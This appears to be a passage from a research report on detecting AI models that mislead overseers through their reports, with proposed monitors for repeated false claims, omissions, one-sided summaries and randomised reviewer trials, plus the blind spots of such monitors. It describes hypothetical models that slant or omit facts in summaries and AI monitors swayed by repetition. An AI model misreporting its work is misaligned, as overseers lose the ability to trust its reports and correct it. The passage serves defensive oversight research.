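Even large studies can be too small to detect subtle effects. The main estimate by Velez and colleagues came from 2,566 people and had a standard error of 0.018, so an effect had to be at least 2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect they found was smaller and only just statistically significant. A similar experiment would need about 5,600 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations.

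### Counting claims that keep coming back

Developers could look for the conditions that produce memory errors instead of testing people. Software could extract the factual claims from everything a model tells one person, group the different wordings of each claim, and compare each claim with the record. It would then count how often the person encountered each unsupported claim over several weeks. The first few exposures have most of the effect on belief, so the software should raise an alert at the second or third.

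Researchers have compared agents' reports with logs one session at a time, but nobody seems to have done so across sessions. Searches for manipulative language, like the one Akbulut and colleagues ran, would miss a false claim in neutral wording, however often the system repeated it.

A high count would not establish an intention to deceive, because a model that reads its earlier reports before writing a new one can copy an honest mistake indefinitely. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in 2% of its reports. If each report were independent, the chance of the mistake appearing in three or more of 20 reports would be only about 0.7%, but copying could make that much more likely. Investigators would need to check whether the claim came from an earlier report before drawing any conclusion.

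This monitor also misses true claims that a model repeats selectively, claims that can't be checked against the record, and repetition through other channels, such as a colleague's slides. The main burden of running it is keeping a history of what each person has read.

### Checking summaries for errors and omissions

False statements are easier to find than omissions because a checker can start from the summary and look for support in the original. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. To find an omission, the checker has to read the original and decide what belonged in the summary.

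Medicine has the most practical experience of this problem, because hospitals now use AI to summarise patients' records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments on such summaries from ten physicians. Most were positive, but physicians who found inaccuracies reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, count 46 omissions and five inventions in that evaluation.

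OmitEHR is an automatic check for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. It works as follows:

1. A model learns from 5,000 past stays which sentences in the notes clinicians reflected in their own summaries.
2. For a new stay, it ranks the sentences in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include them.
3. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and flags those it does not.

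The check takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, so more than four in ten flags were false alarms by that standard. Two clinicians who labelled whether sentences from the notes appeared in a summary also agreed only partly, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

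AI developers could adapt this method to agents' logs, but they would first need examples of good summaries. Hospitals have decades of summaries written by clinicians, but many of the existing reports on agents' work were written by the agents themselves. A checker trained on those reports would not flag the omissions that agents usually make.

COVERAGE-TRACE doesn't require past summaries. It replaces one fact in the original with alternatives and measures how strongly the summary depends on that fact. A summary that covers the fact should depend on it more than one that leaves it out. The result also depends on wording, so Karkehabadi and colleagues present the method as a supplement to other checks. Someone still has to choose which facts to test.

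Neither method measures whether the omissions favour one side, which matters most for steered recall. A simple way to check is to count the favourable and unfavourable events in both the record and the summary. Suppose the week's log contains 40 successes and 10 failures, and the summary mentions eight successes and no failures. If the model had picked eight events at random, it would have missed every failure about 14% of the time, so one such summary is weak evidence. A month of four such summaries would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 months. Most readers would also want a summary to favour failures over routine successes, so leaving out the failures is more suspicious than these probabilities indicate.

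### Giving some reviewers only the record

A more direct way to measure a summary's influence is to withhold it from some reviewers at random. One group would judge the system from the log alone, and the other from the log and the model's summary. Both groups would give their decisions immediately and take a memory test some weeks later. If the reviewers with the summary were consistently more favourable to the system, something in the summary caused the difference.

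The later test could show that memory was responsible, especially if reviewers then reread the log. The immediate decisions could not, because they would reflect every kind of influence, including good arguments and plain lies. A third group should receive a summary written by someone other than the model, because reading any summary may change how carefully people study the log. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a similar control, giving some participants an honest summary and others a misleading one.

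Medicine offers a partial precedent. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI summaries for people admitted with heart failure by comparing physicians' ability to answer questions about particular patients. Testing what readers can answer is more informative than asking whether they like a summary. A version for AI oversight would add the random assignment and the delay.

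The main drawback is reading time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a simulated patient record. At that rate, 135 reviews of the record alone would take about 16 hours, and 6,500 would take over 770. Agents' logs may be much longer. Tired reviewers might also miss things that an honest summary would have pointed out, so their judgments are useful for comparison but shouldn't be treated as the truth.

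Changing the reading order would take less effort than withholding summaries. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI summaries influenced people much more when read before the customer reviews than after, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Reviewers who read the log first might be harder to sway, and assigning the order at random would show how much the summary's position matters. But this test can't detect an influence that is equally strong in both orders.

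### False alarms from honest mistakes

All of these monitors would flag many honest mistakes. One of the medical summaries described a patient's heart valve disease as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate". The error needed correcting because it could have led to the wrong treatment, but nobody would suspect the system of making it deliberately. Honest people omit things too. In the study of simulated patient records, clinicians' summaries left out important information more often than the AI's did.

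Deliberate manipulation is probably much rarer than error, so even an accurate monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a model deliberately slants one report in every 1,000, and a monitor flags 90% of slanted reports and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 reports, it would flag 90 slanted ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. An alert therefore justifies checking the record before a decision, but not concluding that the model is misaligned.

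The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. For example, 10 of 12 errors might make the system look better than it was. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A consistent direction does not establish an intention to deceive, because training alone can produce such a bias, but developers should correct the bias whatever its cause.

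### Privacy

To detect memory errors, monitors would have to collect unusually personal information, including what someone has read, what they now believe and what they have forgotten. An employer could use the same data to judge staff. Overseers who feared this might look up the answers before a memory test, making the test useless. Keeping the results separate from performance reviews and reporting them only for groups would reduce both problems.

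Analyzing conversations in aggregate protects privacy but hides what happens to individual users. Velez and colleagues cite a privacy-preserving analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its Claude models, about 0.5% of which concerned elections or voting. Such figures can show that a subject is becoming more common, but not that one person has heard the same false claim five times. Software on the user's own device might count repeated claims and warn the user without sending the conversations anywhere, though it would need access to a record to check the claims against.

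Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could send chatbots the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers, without using private conversations. They reason that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Such audits should catch a false account that everyone receives. They would probably miss one that depends on a user's history, and could catch selective omission only if the auditors knew what the answers left out.

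### AI monitors with the same weakness

People could not read every report and compare every claim, so AI monitors would have to do much of this work, and they may also be susceptible to repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues found this weakness in three of the small models they tested. When statements were repeated, these models raised their truth ratings most for the ones they had rated least true at first. Repetition would therefore make a monitor with this tendency less reliable on the claims it had most reason to flag.

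Models can also change their answers under repeated pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by repeating the same objection for ten rounds after it had made a correct medical decision. Simple disagreement changed its answer in 22.7% of cases, usually only briefly. Insisting on a specific wrong answer changed its decision less often, but the changes lasted longer and left its final accuracy at 84.1%, the lowest of any condition. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth rounds, though the model had received no new information.

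Before relying on a monitor, developers can test whether repetition makes it less likely to flag a false claim. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers and actions with and without a long stretch of earlier text, which may come from another agent's attempts to persuade the model or from the model's own reading and research. A developer could similarly ask a monitor to assess a false claim with no earlier logs, then with logs that repeat the claim three or ten times. If the monitor flags the claim less often as the repetitions increase, developers should not have it judge claims after reading a month of logs.

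Dividing the work might avoid the problem. Ordinary software could count how often each claim appears, and a fresh copy of the monitor could compare each claim with the record without seeing how often the model had made it. The software would still need a language model to recognise when differently worded sentences make the same claim, but that model wouldn't have to judge whether the claim is true.
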